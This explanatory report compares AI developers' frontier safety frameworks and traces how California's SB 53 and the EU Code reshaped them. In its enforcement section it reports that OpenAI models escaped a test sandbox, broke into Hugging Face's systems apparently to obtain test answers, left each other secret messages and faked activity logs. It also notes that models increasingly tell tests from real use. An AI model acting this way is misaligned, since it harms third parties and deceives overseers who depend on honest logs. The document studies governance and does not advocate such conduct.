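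Microsoft added a new list of capabilities and new tests to its existing AI governance programme. The executives who already ran the programme decide whether to release a model, and the company's existing internal auditors and board oversee the process. A model that rates low or medium goes back to the ordinary responsible AI rules.

Microsoft also calls securing its models the framework's "first priority", as we might expect from a company that began with security. This is weak evidence that this early focus persisted, since Anthropic also put great effort into protecting its model weights.

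A year later, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list. Microsoft links the update to new rules in the EU, New York and California in its change log. It has four threshold levels for weapons but none yet for the two additions, because it is still researching how to test for them. Microsoft also says in the transparency report that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". The list therefore grew from three entries to five with little sign of change in the rest of the safety architecture.

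Microsoft has meanwhile rebuilt its older system, the Responsible AI Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to reorganise it into core requirements for every AI product and scenario requirements for special cases, such as frontier models. Microsoft wanted rules it could update more easily as the technology and the law changed, and its staff had analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. A team that follows the scenario requirements for frontier models should end up with the same duties as under the Frontier Governance Framework. The rebuild comes close to replacing the older system, which is evidence against lock-in, at least for a company that can spare the people.

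Microsoft kept some of the security programme's tools through the rebuilding. It grades the severity of AI faults on a "bug bar" that covers security vulnerabilities and harmful content. Its engineers also use threat modelling, in which they work out how an attacker could misuse a system. More than 3,000 of them attended workshops on applying it to AI agents. Threat modelling starts from what an attacker wants, so it is probably a better basis for work on catastrophic misuse than a privacy form. Microsoft gives no figures on whether its reviews catch more problems as a result.

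### Google

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed four kinds of use that the company would not pursue, including weapons and some forms of surveillance. A central team reviewed projects against the principles and passed the hardest cases to a council of senior executives. Google already had a privacy programme, because a 2011 FTC order required one, with outside audits for 20 years, so the principles were probably not its first framework, though they were its first for AI.

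Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. DeepMind opened in London in 2010, and some of its founders were already worried about advanced AI when Google bought it in 2014. Google therefore combines a parent company that began with privacy rules and a laboratory where people had thought about catastrophic risk from early on.

The result is closest to a parallel system, which Google describes as a complement to its existing practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the second and third versions of Google's framework. The second version named two DeepMind councils and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as bodies that might review decisions, so the parent company's compliance staff had at least a possible role. The third version refers only to an "appropriate governance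 function", so outsiders can no longer tell which side of the company decides.

Other parts of the framework became vaguer too. One threshold in the second version concerned AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The third version compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no number. It also adds harmful manipulation and lets Google consider how much risk a release would add to what competitors' models already pose. Google can evidently revise its original framework. But unlike Anthropic, which explained its rewrite in detail, Google published no detailed reasons for these changes, so they could reflect either learning or a retreat from earlier commitments.

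Google has also changed its 2018 principles. In February 2025, the same month it published the second version of the framework, it dropped the list of uses it would not pursue. The list covered what Google itself would build or sell, whereas the framework mostly covers what other people could do with its models and what the models might do by themselves. There is no sign that work on the framework led Google to drop the list.

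### Meta

The FTC followed the order that Facebook accepted in 2012 with a second one, which came with a $5 billion penalty in 2019 and took effect in 2020. This order regulates the company's tools and division of authority more closely than most laws do. It requires Facebook to review every new or modified product for privacy risks before launch. It also requires a privacy committee of independent directors, regular checks by an outside assessor for 20 years, and certifications of compliance by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

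Meta later used the same kind of review for other risks. In May 2025, the broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and how to address them. The documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews even in sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones.

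Automation could lead a firm to keep using a privacy review that it has extended to new risks for longer. An automated questionnaire takes almost no effort to process, whether or not its questions suit those risks, so the firm has less reason to build a new system.

Meta's first framework for catastrophic risk nevertheless looks much more like a security engineer's threat modelling than a privacy review or anything in the FTC order. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* follows from the commitments the company signed in May 2024. As Stelling and colleagues describe it, staff start from a catastrophe and work backwards to what would cause it. In one scenario, a model carries out every step of a break-in to a well-protected corporate network, for much less than criminals charge for the service. Staff then ask what abilities the model would need.

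In April 2026 Meta published the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes this version as more rigorous and as building on the first. It covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta said it had evaluated its new model, Muse Spark, under the updated framework (Fortune, 2026). It published the framework and the model's safety report on the same day, so outsiders could not examine the new thresholds before Meta applied them.

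This system runs parallel to the privacy programme and seems to have taken little from its division of authority. Stelling and colleagues gave the first version 0% for internal audit and no more than 10% for board oversight, although Meta has had a board committee and an outside assessor for privacy since 2020. The FTC order covers only privacy, so it gives Meta no reason to use the committee or the assessor for other work, and the privacy programme has lasted without being extended to catastrophic risk.

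Meta's long experience with content rules did not make it quicker than OpenAI to deal with the emotional effects of chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta rules document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Microsoft had reviewed AI products since 2019 but introduced a policy on emotional interactions only in the year to mid-2026. These dates do not clearly show that experience with content moderation or product review helped either company act earlier.

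### Chinese developers

Chinese developers began with content obligations. Since March 2022, firms have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. A technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks in training data and generated text, including gender discrimination and the promotion of ethnic hatred.

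The standard sets numerical pass marks, such as requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable pass mark for safeguards in any of the twelve frameworks they studied, none of which is Chinese. A Chinese developer could therefore extend its content tests to cover pathogens with little extra work, by adding questions about them. But refusal tests don't measure a model's underlying knowledge, and DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets users train the refusals away.

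Few Chinese companies have explained publicly how they would handle catastrophic risk. Three that signed the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments or published a framework. Of the 15 other signatories the researchers list, 12 had published frameworks. Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had not, so Chinese firms weren't the only signatories that hadn't published as promised.

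The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, national guidance issued in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its own framework for frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. Neither document binds companies the way the content rules do.

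Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect a developer in this position to put more effort into a measurable duty that a regulator checks than into a vaguer one that nobody enforces. However, these firms might have published just as little if China had no content rules, because no Chinese law requires a frontier safety framework. They may also run tests that they don't publish, and no public data show whether the content rules took staff or money away from such work.

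### Company risk lists and the law at home

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), an older study, allows a rough check on whether a firm's risk taxonomy follows the law of its home country. It reviewed 16 policies from nine developers and eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China line by line, and identified 314 detailed risks in 45 groups. The company policies were mostly rules about what customers may not do with a model.

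China's interim measures on generative AI mention 20 of the 45 groups. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese firms in the study, each covered more than 90% of those 20. DeepSeek's overlap is less telling because its policies covered more than 70% of all 45 groups, as did those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI. A list that long would cover about 14 of any 20 groups chosen at random. Baidu's policy was narrower overall, so its close match with Chinese law is better evidence that the law shaped it.

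The two firms' lists of prohibited uses did not fully cover the use of AI in sensitive services that the measures mention, such as automated control systems and medical information. The firms instead told users in disclaimers to "bear all risks". The gap was in operational dangers, where a mistake could injure someone, rather than in forbidden speech.

Four groups of risks appeared only in the Chinese firms' policies: disrupting social order, offensive language, unfair market practices and fraudulent schemes. Only China's government mentioned disrupting social order, but all three governments mentioned unfair market practices, which none of the seven other developers listed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI named harm to workers, but no company did, including the four headquartered in the United States.

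Whether the rules were binding could explain both results. China's measures applied directly to companies and were already in force. The American order was mostly directed at federal agencies, and the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect. Company lists therefore seem to follow home-country rules when those rules are binding, though this is based on only two Chinese firms. The markets a firm serves may also matter, since DeepSeek had the broadest coverage and was the only one of the nine firms operating in all three jurisdictions.

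This evidence can't separate the effect of the order of duties from the effect of their content. Chinese content law came first, but it was also the only binding AI law these firms faced at home. The lists also changed over time. OpenAI dropped its separate entries on depicting violence and on military uses when it rewrote its usage policies in January 2024. The researchers left out documents such as Anthropic's RSP, so the study can't show whether home-country law shapes how firms classify catastrophic risks.

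### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

The comparison by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI covers catastrophic risk. In December 2025 they scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identification (how a developer finds and models risks), analysis (how much risk it will accept and how it measures that), treatment (safeguards and monitoring), and governance (who decides and who checks).

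Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. A definite commitment scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. The median overall score was 18%. A developer that adopted the best provision found for each criterion would score 54%.

The researchers did not record which duty each firm took on first, so the second column of this table is inferred from each firm's history and line of business. For several firms it is little more than a guess. The scores are percentages.

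| Developer | Probable first framework | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic-risk policy | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | Product rules, then catastrophic-risk policy | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | Unclear | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | Privacy and content rules | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | Privacy, at its parent company | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
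| Microsoft | Security | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | Security | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | Unclear | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia | Product safety and security | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | Possibly catastrophic-risk policy | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | Privacy and content rules | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | Unclear | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

The two developers with the clearest early commitment to catastrophic risk ranked first and second. If the ranking were random, two firms chosen in advance would have a 1 in 66 chance of taking the top two places. Six older companies that probably began with privacy, security or product rules (Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Naver) averaged about 17%, half the leaders' scores.

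Magic, a small start-up that builds AI for programming, does not fit the pattern. It published a policy on dangerous capabilities in 2024, about two years after it was founded. It arguably started with catastrophic risk too, yet it scored only 11%. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, came third, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

The gap between the two leaders and the six older companies was widest in governance, where the leaders averaged 42% and the older companies 19%. This fits poorly with the view that early duties prepare a firm for later ones. Older companies have had auditors, risk committees and compliance officers for decades, which should be among the easiest things to reuse. Combining the industry's best provisions would also have produced the highest score in governance, at 75%, so good examples existed. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the older firms may not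 have carried their existing practices over to their frameworks, or may simply not have described them there.

Some details fit the idea that first frameworks persist. Amazon scored highest on measures to prevent model theft, at 74%, and Microsoft scored 49%, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI and 10% for Meta. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on its security infrastructure, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft also scored highest for internal audit, because it placed the framework under its existing auditors. But both companies sell cloud computing and have to describe their security to customers, which could explain the detail even if security had not been their first duty.

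Nvidia's method of rating risks, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, also seems to come from manufacturing. Manufacturers have long used a very similar formula, as part of failure mode and effects analysis, to rank the ways a part could fail, and Nvidia has supplied chips to carmakers for years. However, Nvidia's framework does not appear to connect these ratings to specific catastrophic scenarios, so the method may do little to address catastrophic risks.

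### Too many differences, too few firms

Comparing these twelve firms can't show that the order of their duties caused these differences. Anthropic and OpenAI are younger than Microsoft, have founders who worried about advanced AI from the start, and depend on selling it. They also aren't independent cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The firms differ in country and resources as well. Naver is a South Korean internet company, and Magic is much smaller than Amazon. No two firms in the table match in all these respects but differ in the order of their duties. Microsoft and Amazon are the closest match and have the same overall score, but they probably began with the same duty, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of order.

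The scores are also based on published documents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a developer may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The firms' ranking depends on what an assessor counts. Meta finished just ahead of Google on these scores, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence such as safety research, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

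Several of the documents have also changed since. Microsoft's 7% for identification was for its 2025 framework. The 2026 version would probably score higher because it describes open-ended tests for unfamiliar risks and explains how the company models particular threats, both of which the criteria reward. Yet Microsoft reports no change in its operational policy. Even a developer that carried out every test promised in a perfect document could miss a dangerous ability, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish between a test and real use.

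## What happened when law was added to voluntary frameworks

When California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, at least 12 developers had published frontier safety frameworks. Unlike a privacy office facing its first AI law, these firms already had tests and procedures for catastrophic risk. Their response helps show how much a legal duty changes a safety architecture that already covers the same risk.

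### What the laws require

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. They must publish a framework and comply with it. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer will then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards.

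The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model evading human control, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

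Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. That flexibility could avoid the problem Anthropic had with its fixed three-month testing schedule.

The EU Code of Practice is optional, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. In a summary of frontier AI laws, METR (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

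| | SB 53 | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published, with redactions allowed | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Named risks | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
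| Outside testing | The developer describes its approach | Expected for most new frontier models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act covers the same developers and risks as SB 53, but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. Illinois will add a yearly independent audit from January 2028. According to METR, the auditor will check whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

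### What lawmakers took from the firms

The California legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frontier frameworks "an industry best practice", but that their reporting was inconsistent and sometimes insufficient.

The most important idea carried over from the voluntary frameworks is the capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy it studied in August 2024 used such thresholds, and SB 53 now requires a framework to explain them. The law also lets a developer include its release report in the system card that many firms already published with a new model.

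Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill that September, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. The company has also said that the frameworks required by the EU Code build on its own RSP. Anthropic benefits from presenting its policy as the model for both, but both clearly resemble it. OpenAI also says that METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies influenced the framework it wrote for these laws.

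Lawmakers added penalties and outside recipients for reports. For example, Anthropic's staff could already report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously within the company, but SB 53 protects staff who take certain concerns to the attorney general. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Lawmakers still asked for more after firms had adopted voluntary frameworks. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a year after Anthropic published the RSP. According to Mission Local, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, then compromised on SB 53, which had neither requirement. The law may therefore resemble the firms' own frameworks partly because that was what Newsom would sign.

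### Enforcement up to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

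An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED attributes the gap partly to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations. But the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit that kind of deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research reported that some of the AI agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI therefore arguably should have reported the incident, although the state would also have to show increased catastrophic risk.

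California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By early December, no fine under SB 53 was publicly known. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models since August 2, but New York's law is not yet in force.

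Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers are complying with SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provided no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

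Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They regard SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own practices and gives government bodies some power to check their claims. They still think California needs stronger arrangements for assessing models and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports.

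SB 53 also lacks the main source of pressure in breach notification laws, the embarrassment of telling customers. Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from its public records law. The public will get only an annual summary without names, starting in 2027. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better.

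### One document or two

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The RSP would remain its voluntary policy and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

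OpenAI made a similar division on May 28, 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. TensorFeed, an AI news site, claims that every major laboratory now has two such documents. That is too broad if Microsoft counts as a major laboratory, because Microsoft updated its existing framework, also titled Frontier Governance Framework, instead of adding a second.

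The table shows which risks each document names. For the two voluntary documents, "yes" means that the company has set a threshold.

| Risk | Anthropic's RSP | Anthropic's compliance framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Research only | Yes, but no specific tiers |
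| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Yes | Research only | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | Yes, but no tiers |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes | Under loss of control |

The two companies' voluntary lists have only two risks in common, whereas their legal lists match almost entirely. Each company's legal document also covers more risks than its voluntary one. Anthropic's compliance framework lists radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks, although the company removed the corresponding parts of the RSP in February 2026. Having the compliance framework may have made it easier to narrow the RSP.

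The thresholds changed less than the lists. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the top two capability tiers for cyberattacks, and for biological and chemical weapons, repeat the Preparedness Framework's "High" and "Critical" levels almost word for word, even though the new framework uses SB 53's much lower figures to describe severe harm. Those figures are 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, compared with the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

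Anthropic's compliance framework also sorts capabilities into tiers. The company says much of the document reflects practices it had followed for years.

The laws let developers choose the decision-maker. SB 53 requires a framework to describe internal governance, and the Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for risks and base launch decisions on whether those risks are acceptable, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) sets out. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which already made recommendations under the Preparedness Framework, now also makes them under the new framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still approves launches under the RSP, and the company's announcement of the compliance framework mentions no new decision-maker. Both firms have parallel documents, but each seems to have met the law mainly by extending a single system.

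### The harmful manipulation test

Harmful manipulation is useful for testing the effect of law because the EU Code names it and SB 53 does not. Here it means using AI to strategically distort people's beliefs or behaviour, for example in a campaign to influence an election.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It removed the category in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through rules for its models and users. Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, mentions critics who thought OpenAI had removed the category quietly. The final EU Code named harmful manipulation in July 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates to September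 22.

Google made its change about ten weeks after the Code, but the timing alone does not show that the Code caused it. Google DeepMind had published tests of its models' persuasive abilities in March 2024, so it may have planned the category anyway. Developers also gave feedback on several drafts of the Code, which had included manipulation since November 2024, so Google could have responded long before July. OpenAI had access to the same drafts when it dropped persuasion from its framework, so the prospect of the Code was not enough to prevent that.

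OpenAI's later behaviour is better evidence. It listed harmful manipulation in its governance framework in May 2026, about ten weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI says it designed this document to meet legal requirements, including the Code, and the document's definition of manipulation closely follows the Code's wording. OpenAI did not restore the category to its Preparedness Framework, so the law is by far the most likely reason it listed the risk at all.

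Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but included it in a description of the same framework in July 2026. The announcement focused on California, so it may have omitted manipulation even if the framework already covered it. Microsoft, which signed the Code, added manipulation in its 2026 update. Meta did not sign, and the framework it published in April 2026 has no manipulation category. We would expect this pattern if the Code led firms to add manipulation, although four or five firms are too few to rule out other explanations.

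The new manipulation category has had little visible effect on tests. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers, and Microsoft has set no thresholds either. OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model deals with influence operations better than testing the model before release. This is plausible, because a campaign depends on networks of accounts that a test wouldn't reveal, but it also spares OpenAI from setting a threshold that its models might cross.

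Similarly, OpenAI's document includes nuclear and radiological weapons in the category that the law requires, but the tiers describe biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 allows California to fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer usually runs ten safety tests before a launch, but has time for only eight in one launch out of five. Under a voluntary framework, it can promise ten and explain the occasional shortfall, but if each shortfall can bring a fine, it has a reason to promise eight.

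At California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the promise of ten would cost an average of $200,000 per launch. That is trivial for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, which takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The EU's maximum penalty for the same firm would be $300 million, or an average of $60 million per launch. California's law probably discourages ambitious promises mainly through the investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity that a violation could bring.

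The developer might still run ten tests after promising eight. The public would see a weaker promise even though the work had not changed. But the law would require only the eight promised tests, so the developer could drop the other two in a later budget cut without breaking its framework.

An early dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, although the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports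 the group's allegation that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and therefore broke the law.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the wording was perfectly clear. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

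Nobody has settled which reading is correct, but the dispute shows that vague wording gives a developer a legal advantage. Besides showing that it kept its promise, the developer can argue about what the promise meant, which it could not do if the wording were clear.

Three months later, OpenAI published its governance framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. In July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder made a second accusation, telling Fortune (2026) that a model in the Hugging Face incident appeared to have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, Calvin said, OpenAI has to introduce prescribed safeguards before continuing development. By then, however, OpenAI had designated the governance framework, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the document California could enforce.

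That document gives OpenAI more discretion than the voluntary one. Its highest cybersecurity tier describes the same abilities as the Critical level, but OpenAI may approve further development and internal use if it judges the remaining risk to be "within acceptable levels". It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might circumvent oversight. In this respect, OpenAI left its more demanding promise in the voluntary document.

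The change may not have been a response to the Midas Project. Anthropic had separated its documents before that dispute began, and EU enforcement was approaching. OpenAI also gives the practical reason that the Preparedness Framework uses different definitions and does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds. A company that kept everything in one document would have to check every experimental idea with its lawyers.

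The incentive to promise less doesn't depend on legislation either, since Karnofsky came to wish that even the voluntary RSP had started less ambitiously. Moving a promise into a voluntary document also doesn't remove all legal risk. SB 53 bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### Protection from later cuts

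Supporters of SB 53 worry more about the effects of having no legal minimum. Anthropic argued in its endorsement that competition could give developers with more powerful models a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A common duty to disclose reduces that pressure, because a competitor can't gain an advantage by publishing nothing. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic said the law would prevent firms from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments. AEI's report on the state laws also presents mandatory transparency as a useful way to hold developers to their safety commitments.

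This protection is mostly procedural. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In the example of the ten tests, it could lower its promise from ten to eight at any time, but it would have to disclose the change. It must still have a framework, publish risk assessments and report certain incidents.

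A legal duty to publish could still protect a safety team's budget. The head of the team can tell the board that the company has to produce a risk assessment for the next launch. One security officer used the SEC's disclosure rule in this way to obtain more money. The argument should help most at firms whose leaders have little interest in catastrophic risk. Nobody has published budgets or staff numbers that would show whether a duty to publish has protected safety teams.

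The law did not protect the most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, KQED reported in July 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It needed no permission, because the law doesn't require a pause and Anthropic had kept the RSP separate from its legal framework. Even if the RSP had been that framework, Anthropic would only have had to publish and explain the change, which it did.

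These cuts are weak evidence against the argument for a legal minimum, because a legal minimum protects only what the law covers. But they show that a minimum based on what firms already disclosed can leave out the commitments that would burden them most.

### Did law make firms more alike?

Law has made developers' published lists of risks more alike. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have different priorities in their voluntary documents, now name the same four main risks in their legal ones. OpenAI's definition of loss of control even includes SB 53's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft, which engineers probably would not have chosen without legal advice. Differences between laws limit this convergence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries still disagree on important definitions and on which developers and models to cover.

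The tools still follow the form of the earliest voluntary frameworks, in which a developer chooses a dangerous capability, tests for it and decides what safeguards to apply. OpenAI's legal framework also relies on security and privacy programmes aligned with older ISO standards to protect its model weights, so duties that predate the frontier laws still shape part of the system.

This is some evidence that order matters, but mainly for the industry as a whole. Because a few developers wrote frameworks first, lawmakers could copy them, and those developers then had less to change. All 12 firms that METR lists had a framework before SB 53 took effect, so no comparable developer started with the law. Capability thresholds may also have survived simply because no one had found a better way to regulate models whose abilities are hard to predict.
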